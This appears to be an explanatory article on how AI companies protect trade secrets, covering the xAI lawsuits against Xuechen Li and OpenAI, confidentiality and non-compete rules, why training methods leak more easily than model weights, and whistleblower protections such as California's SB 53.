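On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI's request for emergency measures in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). She ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and to list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone.

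A criminal investigation complicated the search for the files. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, recounts that the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li then invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Lin ruled that he must attend questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. The threat of prison may deter theft, but here it also gave Li a reason not to say where the files were.

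OpenAI withdrew its job offer. xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of encouraging Li and other employees to steal. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that she found xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had not described any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the revised suit for good on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds her reasoning that asking new hires to talk about past work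 does not amount to encouraging theft. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. Li never started work at OpenAI, so xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used his files. But xAI was probably right to stop him first, because winning damages later would not have undone the disclosure of its secrets.

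### What binds people afterwards

AI companies usually require staff to sign a confidentiality agreement that continues after they leave. xAI's agreement also requires staff to return company files and let the company check that they have deleted private copies. Such a contract makes it easier for the company to sue, though it cannot stop anyone from opening a file. It also helps the company show that it took reasonable steps to keep its information secret, as trade-secret law requires.

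Courts can also forbid the use of stolen secrets. A federal judge in California did so in April 2026, in a dispute between two companies that prepare data for AI developers. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that the judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying information they allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring the other company's employee. The ban on destruction helps preserve files that may be the only proof of what happened.

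Employers in many places can go further with a non-compete agreement, which bars a former employee from working for competitors for a time. California has refused to enforce most of these since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. Beck Reed Riden says California also rejects the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets some courts elsewhere block a move because the new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. The court's order against Li had a similar effect to a non-compete, but xAI first had to present evidence that he had taken files. The restriction was to end once xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted.

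Employers can also put departing staff on garden leave, a paid notice period during which they do no work and may not join a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some staff in Britain away from competitors for up to a year on full pay. Some of what they know is out of date by the time they start a new job. A Californian employer can offer the same pay, but it would probably struggle to stop an employee from giving up the money and joining a competitor.

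Defenders of California's ban on noncompete agreements argue that it lets people spread useful ideas between companies and leave employers they distrust. The freedom to leave also matters for AI safety, because a researcher who thinks a company is being reckless can resign without sitting out of the field for a year. But the ban also leaves companies with almost no legal way to delay the spread of what a departing employee remembers.

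### Why methods can matter as much as weights

Someone who steals weights gets one model, which others will eventually overtake. Someone who learns how the company trained it may be able to build several better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The saving after *t* months is therefore a factor of

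$$2^{t/8}$$

which is 2.8 after one year and 8 after two. If a competitor was two years behind in its methods and learned all the missing ones, it could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. In practice it would learn only some of them, and would still need chips, data and skilled staff.

Methods are also much easier to take than weights. A terabyte of weights takes hours to copy even over a fast connection, but an engineer can explain a training technique in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data cannot prevent. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could readily obtain such knowledge through people, and they were also concerned about employees accidentally revealing something at a conference or a party.

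The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, concern this kind of information. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that meetings there regularly covered sensitive research and unpublished technical progress, and that he was not allowed to attend. If the charges are true, he was trying to learn what executives said, and OpenAI could not have prevented that by locking its files.

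As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people understand the whole system. A team that designs chips for training, for example, may not need to know how another team selects the data. This limits what any one person can take to a competitor, but it also slows research, because colleagues cannot spot mistakes in or combine ideas from projects they know nothing about. The strictest measures include limits on researchers' travel and communication, which many would find hard to accept.

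A company will also find it hard to prove that a competitor used its methods. No lineage test can show that a model's developers learned a technique from a former colleague. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for indirect evidence, as a court did in *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars. An expert testified that a new company could not have independently developed the abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after a former employee left WeRide. The new company had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. Speed alone is weaker evidence in AI, where companies often make sudden progress.

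### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Rules that protect a company's methods from competitors can also hide evidence of danger from the public. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former staff from the promise.

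US law limits what a confidentiality agreement can forbid. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Employers have to mention this right in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot claim extra damages and legal costs from an employee whose agreement omits it.

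California's SB 53 adds protection for employees who report dangers, even if the danger doesn't involve a violation of law. It bars large AI developers from punishing or silencing employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. An engineer who notices the same danger while repairing a server isn't covered and may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

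None of these rules gives employees a general right to pass secrets to journalists or private organisations. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI parted with the three in autumn 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal, they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its procedures and the trust its safety teams depend on. It did not specify what they had shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether the information revealed a danger, a valuable method or both.

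A company could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance which independent organisations its staff may consult and giving those organisations secure access to what they need. Employees would then have less reason to send files through private channels. This would work only if the company could not limit the list to the organisations least likely to criticise it.
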